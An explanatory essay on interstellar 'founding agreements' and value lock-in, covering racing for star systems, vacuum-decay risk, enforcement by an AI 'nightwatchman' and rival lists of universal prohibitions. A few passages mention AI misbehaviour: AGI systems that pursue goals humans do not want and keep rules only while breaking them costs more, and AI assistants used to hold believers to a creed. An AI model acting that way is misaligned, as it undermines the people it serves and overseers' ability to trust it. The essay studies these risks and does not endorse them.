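# Founding agreements that limit later local decisions without locking in values

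## What a founding agreement is and what counts as locking in values

A founding agreement is a set of rules that the main factions of a civilisation accept early on and intend to bind the societies that descend from them. A faction is any group with its own values and enough power to affect the negotiation, such as a state, a company, a religion, a movement or a group of AI systems. Some writers on the long-term future propose making such an agreement before humanity, or the machines it builds, settles other star systems. It would set a few common rules, such as a ban on slavery, and leave everything else to local choice. Nobody has negotiated one, and most of the literature is essays and forum posts.

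The proposal rests on two forecasts about technology. One is that settlement of the stars could begin quickly and be very hard to reverse. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the sun's total output over minutes or hours could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each spacecraft would carry an AI and small robots able to build an industrial base on arrival.

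The other forecast is that institutions could become far more durable than any in history. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do nearly all human cognitive work. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it feasible to store a detailed statement of values without loss, and to build institutions of AI systems that pursue those values for millions of years and plausibly trillions. They say little about whether anyone would choose to do this. They are confident that information can survive and that a dominant institution could fend off disruption, but less sure that AI systems would keep their original goals as they continue to learn.

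The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, puts smarter-than-human AI probably one to ten years away if companies continue on their present course. It includes a supplement on governing space. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that a country or company with a temporary technical lead could seize unowned resources in the solar system and turn that lead into permanent material superiority. Neither development has happened, but both bear on decisions that people may face soon. In November 2026, President Trump asserted a right for America to develop and settle the solar system under US law, as Dinner (2026) reported in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*. Unlike a proclamation, which one party makes on its own authority, a founding agreement would need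 the consent of the other parties.

### Lock-in as a change in what is likely

The people who write such an agreement might impose their values on everyone who comes later. This is usually called "lock-in", but the term needs a more exact definition than its everyday one.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in in terms of probability. A feature of the long-term future locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, because only a much smaller set of possibilities still has a non-trivial chance. The probabilities are the forecasts of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats the weather or the DNA of future people as random.

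Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition. So does a case where independent groups launch settlers in many directions and can never again coordinate with one another. Nobody in that case has decided anything about values, but futures that need global coordination are no longer possible.

Global value lock-in is the narrower idea that matters most for a founding agreement. It happens when powerful actors who might have ended up with many different values all come to hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever leave that set. The lock-in need not be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues would still use the term if it ended a billion years later, when Earth's descendants met aliens.

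The definition does not mention what people are *able* to change. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord had described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it requires deciding who counts as having which options, which is difficult when the actors are AI systems built to dislike certain changes. MacAskill similarly objects that a definition based on impossibility misses what he considers one of the central cases, a ruling group that could alter society at any time but never will.

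Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess from the settled opinion of a society that has thought for a long time, is unlikely to change its mind and would still listen to a new argument. In both cases the range of likely values has narrowed. Most people would want a founding agreement to prevent the first and permit the second, so the definition alone is not enough to decide what the agreement should rule out.

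MacAskill regards it as the best definition available but still finds the term awkward. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", by which he means an effect that could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. His example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The winner's system of government might change many times afterwards, so no particular state of society would be permanent, but which country won could still shape everything later.

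Under the new term, lock-in is also a matter of degree. MacAskill points out that no threshold marks where uncertainty becomes "notable" or a reduction "significant". Suppose, for illustration, that ten systems of value each have a 10% chance of becoming dominant. A rule that eliminates one and leaves the others at about 11% each reduces the uncertainty slightly. A rule that leaves one system with a 99% chance removes almost all of it. A rule that leaves two systems at 45% each and splits the remaining 10% among the others falls somewhere between, and people could reasonably disagree about what to call it. Duration and reach are also matters of degree, since a rule may hold for a century or a billion years, in one settlement or in all of them.

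Lock-in can also build up over time. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution need not be fully stable at the start, since it can secure a few decades of stability and use them to arrange for more. MacAskill calls the runaway version "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders secure ten years in power, use them to secure twenty, and then forty. He also suggests that the whole world might commit to a few minimal moral norms that lead step by step to something much more thorough. This is a serious difficulty for any founding agreement, because even a short one may have large effects.

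Two technical conditions would make early choices especially durable. Technological maturity is the point at which nearly every technology that can be invented has been. After that, new inventions would no longer upset the existing order the way the printing press did when it helped to spread Protestantism. Defence dominance is a state of technology in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Past periods of defence dominance were temporary because new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches, but MacAskill thinks widespread settlement of space could plausibly make defence dominance last. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever receives them first can keep them, whether they were allocated first come first served, by auction or by a more principled method. This is conjecture about weapons that do not exist, but if it is right, the starting allocation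 may matter more than anything in the agreement about values.

### Outcomes, procedures and boundaries

An agreement can fix three kinds of rules. An outcome rule prescribes how people live. A procedural rule sets out how they make decisions. A boundary rule forbids anyone to do certain things to others.

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four goals that a durable institution might serve, and three of them fit these headings: reverence for a particular religion is an outcome, democratic decision-making is a procedure, and a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction is a boundary. The other, always doing what some particular group of humans would have wanted, has the form of a procedure because it specifies whose judgement settles each question. In effect, though, it is close to an outcome rule, because that group's values would govern every later decision.

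So the form of a rule is only a rough guide to its effect. Outcome rules generally restrict later choices the most and boundary rules the least, but a badly designed procedure can rule out nearly everything, and a broad outcome rule can rule out rather little. For example, "Everyone must have enough to eat" is an outcome rule compatible with almost any way of life. A better way to tell a constraint from a lock-in is to look at which values can still be adopted once the rule is in force, who can adopt them, and how hard it is to do so.

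The list of values that survive shows how far the range has narrowed, which is what the probabilistic definition measures. Asking who can adopt them distinguishes values that a person may hold in private from values that a society may act on, and restrictions inside one settlement from restrictions everywhere. Adopting a value may mean arguing with the neighbours, losing an election, emigrating or fighting a war against an enforcer that cannot lose. How hard it is to adopt a value also distinguishes the two cases that Finnveden and colleagues' definition treats as the same, the reflective society, where a dissenter with a good argument can easily make it, and the society that froze someone's first guess, where the dissenter has to defeat the institution.

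The test measures how much a rule constrains, and a rule that constrains heavily may still be good. A ban on slavery, for example, deliberately rules out the values of slaveholders. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that enshrining some basic human rights for a very long time might be good.

### Three sample clauses

If a founding agreement says "Everyone follows religion X," people and societies can hold values incompatible with X only by breaking the agreement and overcoming whoever enforces it. If enforcement is strong, this is full global value lock-in. A softer agreement that required only outward observance would let individuals change their minds in private, but no government could act on their new beliefs, so the values of those in power would remain fixed.

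The result is different if a single settlement adopts the same clause for itself. Commenters discussing *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum argued about roughly this case. The scenario includes rules against slavery and torture. One defender compared the arrangement to the "live and let live" settlements that ended wars of religion, and doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years. A critic asked what would stop believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful. The defender granted that some would, but expected them to hold only a small share of space, because it would take an unusual mix of religious orthodoxy and strategic thinking about advanced AI. The critic thought no strategy was needed, because among billions of believers someone would do it, and the practice would then spread through imitation and competitive displays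 of loyalty. The defender's doubt about lasting dogma relies on past experience, in which no believer had a machine that could hold a creed constant, so the critic's worry stands. Under the test, the harm is local at first. Outsiders keep every option they had, while the members, and above all their children, may have none unless they can leave. The harm becomes global only if the practice reaches nearly everyone with power.

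The clause *"No settlement may conquer another"* is a constraint and not value lock-in, because a settlement can still adopt nearly any values by persuading its own people. The exceptions are values that require rule over unwilling outsiders, whether for glory or to spread a faith by force. The clause also forbids a settlement from invading a neighbour to free prisoners held there, which is a real moral loss that the clause does nothing to reduce. If technology already favours defence heavily, the clause changes little, because few would try conquest anyway. It matters most where attack is easy, and there it also depends most on enforcement.

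The clause does tend to freeze the distribution of territory, though not values. Those who hold territory when it takes force keep it, and a new idea that wins over people without territory has few resources behind it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reply to the scenario's closing chapter, makes a related complaint about a future in which wealth from before AGI becomes permanent rights over galaxies. The distribution of power in that future stays the same whatever people believe. The reply also argues that this results from design choices, particularly letting people sell their claims, and not from ownership as such. A boundary rule can therefore avoid locking in values and still leave most people with little ability to act on theirs.

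A founding agreement might allow its rules to be changed by a two-thirds vote. On paper, this rules out no values, because people can adopt a new one by persuading two-thirds of the voters. In practice, much depends on how the votes are spread. With ten equal factions, seven can rewrite the agreement and four can block any change. A single faction with slightly more than a third of the votes can veto any change for as long as it keeps that share. If it has two-thirds, it can enact the clause about religion X and then abolish voting.

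This clause can also fail less visibly. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose preferences someone has designed, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. An electorate designed by its predecessors to approve of the existing rules would never produce a two-thirds vote for change, even if the vote stayed open and dissent went unpunished. "By whom" therefore has to cover people who do not exist yet, and whether they could come to other views through their own reflection. That requires a judgement about their upbringing and design, which cannot be made from the text of a voting rule.

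Procedural rules are still the most promising way to combine stability with change. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything "except for a few endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting and moral reflection. Judging by the three sample clauses, the list of endorsed sources seems to need as much attention as what the institution keeps stable.

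### Viatopia

A founding agreement also needs some purpose beyond keeping the peace, and those who propose one usually do not claim to know what the best society would be. MacAskill's answer is "viatopia", which he introduced in *Better Futures* (2025) as a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He thought it would plausibly have very low existential risk, room for many moral points of view, many futures still open and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), his fuller treatment, describes an intermediate state that is "on track" for a near-best future. The later definition is stricter, because a society that is able to guide itself well may still fail to do so.

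Viatopia means roughly "by way of this place", and MacAskill describes it as a waystation. People lost in the wilderness may not know where to go, but they know that higher ground would give them a better view. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal end-state and aims for it, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. One form viatopia might take is the long reflection, a proposed period in which a safe civilisation works out its values before taking irreversible steps.

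Viatopia is a condition of society, and a founding agreement is a tool that might produce or protect it. Either could exist without the other. A lucky balance of power and a habit of open debate might amount to viatopia without any treaty, though nothing would protect it if the balance shifted. A few strong factions could also sign an agreement that divided the stars among themselves and let each impose its creed on everyone inside its borders. That would meet the definition of a founding agreement but leave most people worse placed to find a good future.

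MacAskill's provisional list of what viatopia might contain includes material abundance, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and collective deliberation in which better arguments tend to win. A founding agreement would most directly serve two other goals on the list, which are keeping a wide variety of futures possible and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. These two goals conflict whenever the people who want to overturn the arrangement also want a different future.

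## The argument that keeping the future open requires some fixed rules

### The lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that a society cannot keep its options open by leaving everything subject to change. He calls this problem the "lock-in paradox" and writes that we need to "lock in some institutions and ideas" so as "to prevent a more thoroughgoing lock-in of values" (p. 101, Oneworld edition). Persson and Savulescu discuss this sentence in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024).

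The economist Robin Hanson quotes the surrounding argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias. MacAskill expects that, without restraints on competition, the ideologies best at producing military power and most determined to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress all the others. He would protect certain forms of free speech, among other institutions, so that better ideas can spread by persuasion. He also considers international limits on any one country's population, modeled on antitrust law.

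MacAskill treats such rules as a means to an end. In a passage that appears in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that if lock-in is coming anyway, open-minded values are better than narrow ones, but that removing the risk of value lock-in altogether would be better still. Fixed rules are compatible with this aim because people can fix some things and leave others open. For example, a country can make elections very hard to abolish so that its voters can keep changing everything else.

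Applied to the settlement of space, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Without common rules, some actors will close off options for everyone.
2. Across interstellar distances, nobody can correct this afterwards.
3. Common rules can prevent it without dictating values.
4. So people should fix some rules early.

### Racing and selection

Actors can close off options without meaning any harm. Suppose two groups race for a star system worth 100 units of resources, and each can spend either 10 or 40 units on getting there. The bigger spender wins, and equal spenders have equal chances. If both spend 10, each has an expected gain of 40, but either could spend 40 instead, win for certain and gain 60. If the rival spends 40, matching it brings an expected gain of 10, while spending 10 brings a certain loss of 10. Each group therefore does better by spending 40 whatever the other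 does, and together they use up 80 of the 100 units. The title of Hanson's 1998 paper on interstellar colonisation, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", describes the result. A rule that capped spending, or that decided in advance who receives the system, would leave both groups better off.

Races can also change which values are common. Imagine one group that puts everything into further settlement and doubles its territory each round, and another that spends part of its wealth on art and comfort and grows by 80%. After 30 rounds, the first group holds about 24 times as much territory as the second, although nobody decided that its values were better. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in a talk called "Can Goodness Compete?"

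The pressure may be weaker than this example implies. A group with generous values can expand quickly at first and spend on those values later, so competition favours patience more directly than it favours greed. The race still wastes resources, however, because a generous group that joins it wastes them too.

### Disasters that could spread between stars

Settling space can protect a civilisation from disasters that affect only one planet, such as an asteroid impact. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, points out that it does not protect against disasters that can travel between stars. Stone's candidates include self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations, strange matter (a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact) and vacuum decay, a collapse of the present state of space.

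Stone roughly estimates how likely each candidate is to be possible, then how likely it is to be able to end a galactic civilisation. The guesses are 100% and 75% for self-replicating machines, 20% and 80% for strange matter, and 50% and 100% for vacuum decay. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of these three is a real threat is about 90%. In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone is less confident and puts the chance that such threats are real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day".

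A critic in the comments on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thinks even this is too high. The critic argues that most of the listed disasters either can be defended against or rely on shaky physics, and that a civilisation that has surrounded even one star with energy collectors would be almost impossible to wipe out unless our understanding of physics is badly wrong. The critic would call the danger a tail risk rather than a probable doom. Stone replies that each item may be easy to dismiss separately, but that one or two on the list are probably real.

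Vacuum decay is the hardest of these to dismiss, because there is no obvious defence against it. Physicists use "vacuum" for the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. Our vacuum may be "metastable", meaning that it is only a local minimum, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If so, a large enough bubble of a lower-energy state would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

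Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, identified 105 specialists and received 20 replies. On average, respondents put the chance that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6%, but seven answered between 70% and 95%, seven between 0% and 10%, and six said 50%, often to indicate that nobody can know.

The next question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven respondents put the chance at zero. Four argued that the universe would already have decayed under the extremely violent conditions it has been through. Five answered between 90% and 100%, because they thought a sufficiently motivated civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. The paper gives a mean of 18.8%, which does not fit these answers, since five answers of at least 90% among twenty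 respondents would bring the mean to at least 22.5%. Whichever figure is right, almost no respondents held a view near the average. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared that the press would portray existing particle colliders as dangerous.

In *Destroying the universe*, Damon Binder estimates a chance of around 25% that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. One possible route is through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. Binder thinks this field is 70% likely to be metastable. If it is, Binder estimates a 10% chance that someone could trigger decay by creating the right configuration of Higgs particles, and a 6% chance that they could do so with tiny black holes (20% that such black holes can cause decay, times 30% that anyone could make them). Together, these estimates give the Higgs route a chance of roughly 10%. The other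 route depends on the unknown physics of quantum gravity. Binder estimates an 80% chance of metastability there and a 20% chance that someone could exploit it, which gives 16%. The chance that at least one route works is therefore 1 − (0.90 × 0.84), or about 24%.

The Higgs route requires less than a kilojoule of energy, but the particles would have to converge as a single inward-moving shell, and Binder sees no reliable way to prepare one. Binder expects no danger from the next few generations of colliders, because natural cosmic rays have already caused more energetic collisions. But Binder concludes that if the decay can be triggered, a fully laissez-faire approach to settling space is inadvisable, because any sufficiently advanced civilisation could destroy most of what the others had built. A few settlements would survive at the outer frontier, where the expansion of the universe would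 keep the bubble from reaching them.

All these figures are personal judgements about physics, and nobody can test them yet. But the premise does not depend on their being high. Even a 10% chance that any one settlement could destroy nearly all the others would justify much effort to prevent it.

### How small risks add up

Suppose N settlements each have an independent chance p of starting such a disaster at some time in their history. The probability that they all avoid starting one is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

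If p, each settlement's risk, is one in a million, the combined risk is about 0.1% for a thousand settlements, 63% for a million, and more than 99.99% for ten million. To keep the combined risk below 1% with ten million settlements, each would have to keep its own risk to about one in a billion. Stone quotes Toby Ord's similar point that a galactic civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries of this kind of risk every century.

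The result depends heavily on the assumption that each settlement's risk is independent, but all settlements are subject to the same laws of physics. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the disaster is possible at all and that, if it is, each settlement has a four in a million chance of causing it. Given that uncertainty, the average chance per settlement is still one in a million. Yet the chance of at least one disaster among ten million settlements is now about 25%, because there is a 75% chance that no settlement can cause one. The calculation is alarming only if the disaster is physically possible, and the physicists disagree about whether it is.

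Settlements may also behave alike. Stone regards moral convergence as one of the strongest reasons to be less worried, since civilisations that come to agree about what matters are unlikely to gamble with everyone's survival, even if they agree about nothing else. Settlements might also act alike if they all ran on similar AI systems. If all settlements made exactly the same choices, the total risk would be p itself, one in a million. But similar settlements also share weaknesses, and one dangerous idea or software flaw could disable them all. Likewise, a common rule can lower the risk in every settlement at once, but any loophole in it exists everywhere.

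Stone thinks the most likely motive for deliberately starting a galactic disaster would be to end astronomical suffering, meaning suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. A settlement might, for example, create vast numbers of digital minds and mistreat them. The victims would lose everything, but settlements elsewhere would keep all their options, so the case for banning such cruelty rests on the suffering itself, rather than on keeping the future open for everyone. Stone's point connects the two concerns, because tolerating extreme cruelty in one place gives people elsewhere a motive to destroy the whole civilisation.

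### Correcting mistakes at a distance

*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) considers a civilisation that spreads from galaxy to galaxy while the universe expands. If its frontier moves faster than about 0.26 times the speed of light, most of the territory it eventually settles will never be able to send a signal home, so nobody at home could hear about what happens there or correct it.

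A short calculation gives the same figure. It uses distances on a map that stretches with the universe, where 1 is the furthest that light leaving today can ever travel. The unit of time is the time light takes to cover one unit of distance. A frontier moving at a fraction v of the speed of light eventually reaches distance v. Settlers arrive at distance x at time x/v, and their message home takes a further x, so it arrives only if x/v + x is less than 1, or x is less than v/(1 + v). Volume grows with the cube of distance, so settlers can send a message home from 1/(1 + v)³ of the territory. This share is one half when v is 0.26 and one eighth near the speed of light. If the settlers must also be able to receive a reply, the share near the speed of light falls to one twenty-seventh.

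These limits apply between distant galaxies. Inside the Milky Way, a message takes about four years to reach the nearest star and around 100,000 years to cross the disc, so people could still protest and even send help, though often far too late. The first launch isn't necessarily irreversible either. Stone notes that a mission sent in the next couple of decades would probably travel far below the speed of light, so faster ships could later catch up with the settlers and invite them to join a common system of rules.

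Whether outsiders could change anything once they arrived depends on the balance between attack and defence. Avi Parrack distinguishes three cases.

In an offence-dominated universe, attacking takes fewer resources than defending, and any breakaway civilisation may threaten the survival of the rest. Parrack thinks civilisations would then need some form of common government just to stay alive.

In a defence-dominated universe, monstrous settlements can survive as well as peaceful ones. If one of them practises endless torture, its neighbours may be unable to stop it, even by force. Common rules are necessary here too, and settlers have to take the rules with them because nobody can impose them later. The proposed nightwatchman, an AI enforcer that every settlement would carry with it, is one way to do this.

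In a goodness-dominated universe, good societies win by default, perhaps because maturing civilisations converge on the same moral truths. Anyone could then buy a probe and found a civilisation without a permit. Parrack thinks this is unlikely but allows that the universe may favour good societies enough for us to get by without careful planning.

Forecasts about the balance between attack and defence are not stable. In 2025 Stone expected attack to win at the limits of technology, citing nuclear weapons, which could destroy within an hour a country that took centuries to build. By 2026 Stone thought basic physics made defence more likely to win. The balance may also differ between weapons, since a star system might be impossible to conquer but still have no protection against vacuum decay. Early rules would be most valuable in that case, because nobody could stop a neighbour from building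 a vacuum decay device or survive its use.

### Whether the rules would stay small

The claim that rules can prevent all this without dictating values is the most vulnerable part of the argument. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which a brief hold on power gives someone time to arrange a longer one, also applies to rules. His example in the Forethought essay is the US Constitution, whose drafters wrote in liberal values that have lasted in modified form for over 250 years. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on the same ideas, those eighteenth-century drafters would have shaped the far future without any means of controlling it directly.

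A ban on triggering vacuum decay could grow in a similar way. The ban might be one sentence long, but enforcing it would mean inspecting the relevant machines, then the factories that could make their parts, and then stopping anyone who planned to abolish the inspections. According to Stone, a system able to prevent galactic disasters would have to spread at least as fast as settlement and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would also have to know every route to catastrophe, observe all activity along those routes and have the power to intervene. Stone remarks that several of these conditions amount to a description of God, and admits that the whole system feels authoritarian.

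In a related objection to MacAskill's book, Hanson accepts that competition may lead values to converge in the long run, but expects this to happen much faster once central bodies can regulate competition. If he is right, giving central bodies this power to prevent convergence would speed it up. Persson and Savulescu fear the opposite failure. They interpret the paradox as a proposal to lock in tolerance, and argue that a tolerant order may let intolerant groups grow until they win a violent confrontation and impose a fuller lock-in of their own.

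A ban on conquest largely answers the worry about tolerance, since it restrains intolerant groups without forbidding their beliefs. But somebody must be strong enough to enforce the ban, which raises Hanson's objection again.

How intrusive enforcement must be depends on what the rule forbids. By Binder's figures, the accelerator for the Higgs route would be about 25 times as long as the distance from Earth to the Moon, so inspectors could look for one without reading private communications. Stone also discusses capping the resources any settlement may own below the amount needed to start a disaster, and quotes Jacob Watts's suggestion of a monitoring system that deletes irrelevant data and can raise an alarm but has little power of its own. Suffering inside a computer is much harder to police this way because it might look like any other computation from outside. A founding agreement could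 therefore ban the largest weapons with a modest loss of freedom, but a ban on hidden cruelty would require inspectors to see far more of what people do.

Some critics object to constraining distant descendants at all. Suppose an ancient people had believed that society would collapse without human sacrifices to a rain god, and had bound everyone after them to continue the practice. Our own rules may look just as bad to people who know more than we do. These critics would prefer to leave later generations a full record of our reasoning, so that they can decide whether the reason for each rule still holds. Others think trying to bind descendants is futile, because settlers beyond the reach of any signal will do as they like.

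One reply to the example is that the ancient people were wrong about the facts. They cared about survival, and a rule protecting survival would have let them drop the sacrifices once they understood the weather. This is a reason to write rules about ends rather than methods, but it does not help if a people values the sacrifice for its own sake. A second reply is that if the founders fixed no rules, values would keep drifting until a less scrupulous group locked in its own. As for the objection that fixed rules are futile, the founders would influence distant settlements almost entirely through what they sent at the start, so a rule built into the first probes has some chance of lasting, while later instructions have none. But that chance comes from denying the settlers an easy way to remove the rule, which is what the critics object to.

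### Early rules and permanent rules

Even if all three premises hold, they do not show that people should write permanent rules now. Stone expects any detailed plan made today to be very bad, and expects superintelligence to replace it if people manage to align such a system with their aims. Binder hopes that collider data from the early 2030s will help show whether the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, implies a metastable vacuum, but whether that theory still holds at the relevant energies will likely stay unknown for much longer. An agreement made before this is known would have to forbid dangers that its drafters cannot yet describe.

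Another option is to delay departure. Stone proposes a ban on interstellar travel until people have worked out which disasters are possible and how to govern a galaxy. This would keep everyone close enough to be corrected for now, without committing later settlements to particular rules. But it is still a shared rule that has to bind every actor able to launch a probe.

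## What the agreement might forbid everywhere

Once any ban on early departure ended, settlers would need rules to take with them. The agreement's common floor is the set of rules that apply in every settlement, whatever its people decide. Several writers have proposed short lists of prohibitions for this floor, but the lists overlap little.

### Three short lists

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. The property rule would help stop settlers from wasting resources in a race for territory. Forethought describes this waste, the destruction of the universe, and astronomical suffering as harms that one rogue star system could impose on the others. Suffering fits that description only if outsiders regard the pain of strangers as a loss to themselves.

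*AI 2040* has rules against slavery and torture, along with a set of "Universal Rights" in its epilogue. The AI Futures Project lists its plan for governing space under "speculative analysis". Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

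The other list comes from a 2026 forum post, whose author suggests four outcomes that nearly everyone would rule out: immortal sadistic dictators, forcing people to live forever against their will, a stagnant monoculture everywhere forever, and designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering. The author admits that opposition to some of these may be less universal than it seems.

| Harm | Forethought's code | *AI 2040*'s two bans | Forum post |
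|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster that spreads between stars | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| Seizing a neighbour's territory | Forbidden | Left to separate property rules | Not covered |
| Torturing one person | Too small to count | Forbidden | Not covered by name |
| Suffering on a vast scale | Forbidden | Forbidden if it counts as torture | Covered only in part |
| Forced immortality | Not covered by name | Not covered by name | Ruled out |
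| Painless killing | Not covered by name | Not covered by name | Not covered by name |

All three proposals try to prevent extreme suffering, but they measure it differently. A settlement that tortured a hundred prisoners would break the rules of *AI 2040* but probably not Forethought's code, since a hundred victims is far below an astronomical number. Forethought wants its enforcer to intervene only against harms on a galactic scale, leaving local governments to protect individual victims.

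The gap in the last row is serious. A government that painlessly killed a peaceful minority would break none of these prohibitions, unless "property" includes people's ownership of themselves or the Universal Rights include a right to life. The list probably omits a ban on murder because it seemed too obvious to mention, but an enforcer that applied only the written list would have no instruction to act.

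The ban on a stagnant monoculture has a different problem, which is that no single settlement can break it. If a thousand settlements each freely copied the same culture, none would have wronged anyone, but the result would still be the monoculture the agreement forbids. The ban therefore works better as a statement of the agreement's purpose than as an enforceable rule.

### Agreement for different reasons

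Supporters of a common floor think people can agree on it more easily than on a goal. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described how this could work through an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Christian may oppose slavery because every person is made in God's image, a utilitarian because slavery causes misery, and a libertarian because people own themselves. They can all sign the same ban without settling who is right. To agree on a goal, such as the best use of a galaxy, they would have to rank whole ways of life.

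The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a precedent for this. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's study of the Declaration's philosophical basis, reported that people with opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. But the Declaration was not binding, and Saudi Arabia, which abstained, kept slavery legal until 1962. People with deep differences can therefore agree on a text, but agreeing is much easier when nobody will enforce it.

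Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, or "modus vivendi". Toleration between sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants was a truce, because each side believed that rulers should uphold the true faith and might have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. People in an overlapping consensus keep to the rules even when power shifts in their favour, because their own values support those rules. A founding agreement would need this kind of support to outlast the balance of power in which the factions signed it.

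The analogy is weaker for artificial minds. Rawls had in mind citizens of one democracy who accept each other as free and equal. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect that AGI systems will by default pursue goals that humans do not want, which would make them strategic competitors with humans. Such an AI might obey a ban on torture only while it stood to lose more than it gained by breaking it. The agreement would then be a truce, even if the AI had signed the same text as everyone else.

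Future people pose another problem, because they cannot take part in the negotiation and may have beliefs that nobody holds yet. Their later approval will also be hard to interpret if some of them are designed minds. When a Buddhist and a libertarian both accept a rule, their agreement is some evidence that people with very different views can accept it. If one faction builds a billion minds to like the rule, the approval of those minds adds nothing to that evidence.

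### The values inside a short list

Even a short list of prohibitions favours some values over others. Forethought compares its enforcer to the minimal state described by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which protects people and property and does little else. Socialists would object that such a state is not neutral. A rule protecting property benefits whoever owns something when the rule takes effect, and it has to specify what people can own. If a settlement's law treats digital minds as software, a property rule without a ban on slavery would protect their owners' title to them.

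The other prohibitions also favor some values over others. Ruling out forced immortality implies some right to die, which many religious traditions reject. A ban on astronomical suffering conflicts with the belief that sinners deserve endless punishment. Forethought accepts that its proposal would make the future worse for people with certain ideas of freedom, self-determination or privacy, because enforcement would involve fairly extensive surveillance.

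A floor can still be worth having, because some values deserve to be ruled out. But its supporters cannot truthfully call it neutral, and a faction asked to sign the agreement is entitled to know which of its practices would become illegal.

### What counts as torture or slavery

International law already defines slavery and torture. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The 1984 UN Convention against Torture defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe physical or mental suffering for a purpose such as punishment or coercion, with at least the acquiescence of a public official. This definition excludes pain that arises only from lawful punishments. It would also exclude the actions of a company that made a trillion minds suffer as an unintended by-product of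 its computing.

Founders could define torture narrowly, as deliberately inflicting severe pain on an unwilling victim, or broadly enough to include any severe suffering that someone causes or could have prevented. They could likewise limit slavery to forcing someone to work, or extend it to any owner-like control over another mind, even if that mind does not object. According to the space plan in *AI 2040*, finding the exact boundaries might take serious thought by superintelligent AI.

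**Suffering as part of a good life.** A settlement might be able to abolish pain but keep illness, grief and gruelling initiation rites because its members think a life without hardship is shallow. The narrow reading permits this for willing adults, but the broad reading requires every settlement to abolish severe pain, and that requirement itself rests on a controversial view of how to live.

*AI 2040* raises the possibility of an exception for experiences necessary for a strongly positive life. This seems reasonable for a mountaineer, but a tyrant could also invoke it by claiming that suffering improves his subjects. Asking the people who suffer would expose most such claims, but it would not help children born into the settlement, who never chose its customs.

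Forethought's wording also raises the problem of how to add up suffering. Suppose a quadrillion people (10^15) each have one hour of severe pain in an otherwise happy life. That adds up to about 114 billion years of severe pain. If the code counts total suffering, this civilisation may be committing an atrocity. If the code subtracts suffering from happiness, a settlement could torture a minority as long as the majority was happy enough. A limit on how much any one person suffers would avoid both results, but the enforcer would again have to judge individual cases.

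**Simulated minds.** A historian might simulate a medieval plague in such detail that the simulated people feel it. This would be torturing thousands of people if anything that can feel pain counts as a victim, but merely running software if only humans count. The disagreement is partly factual, because nobody yet knows which computations feel anything. A system that predicts people's behaviour closely enough might even create suffering minds by accident, which some writers call "mindcrime". The narrow reading, which covers only intended pain, would not forbid this.

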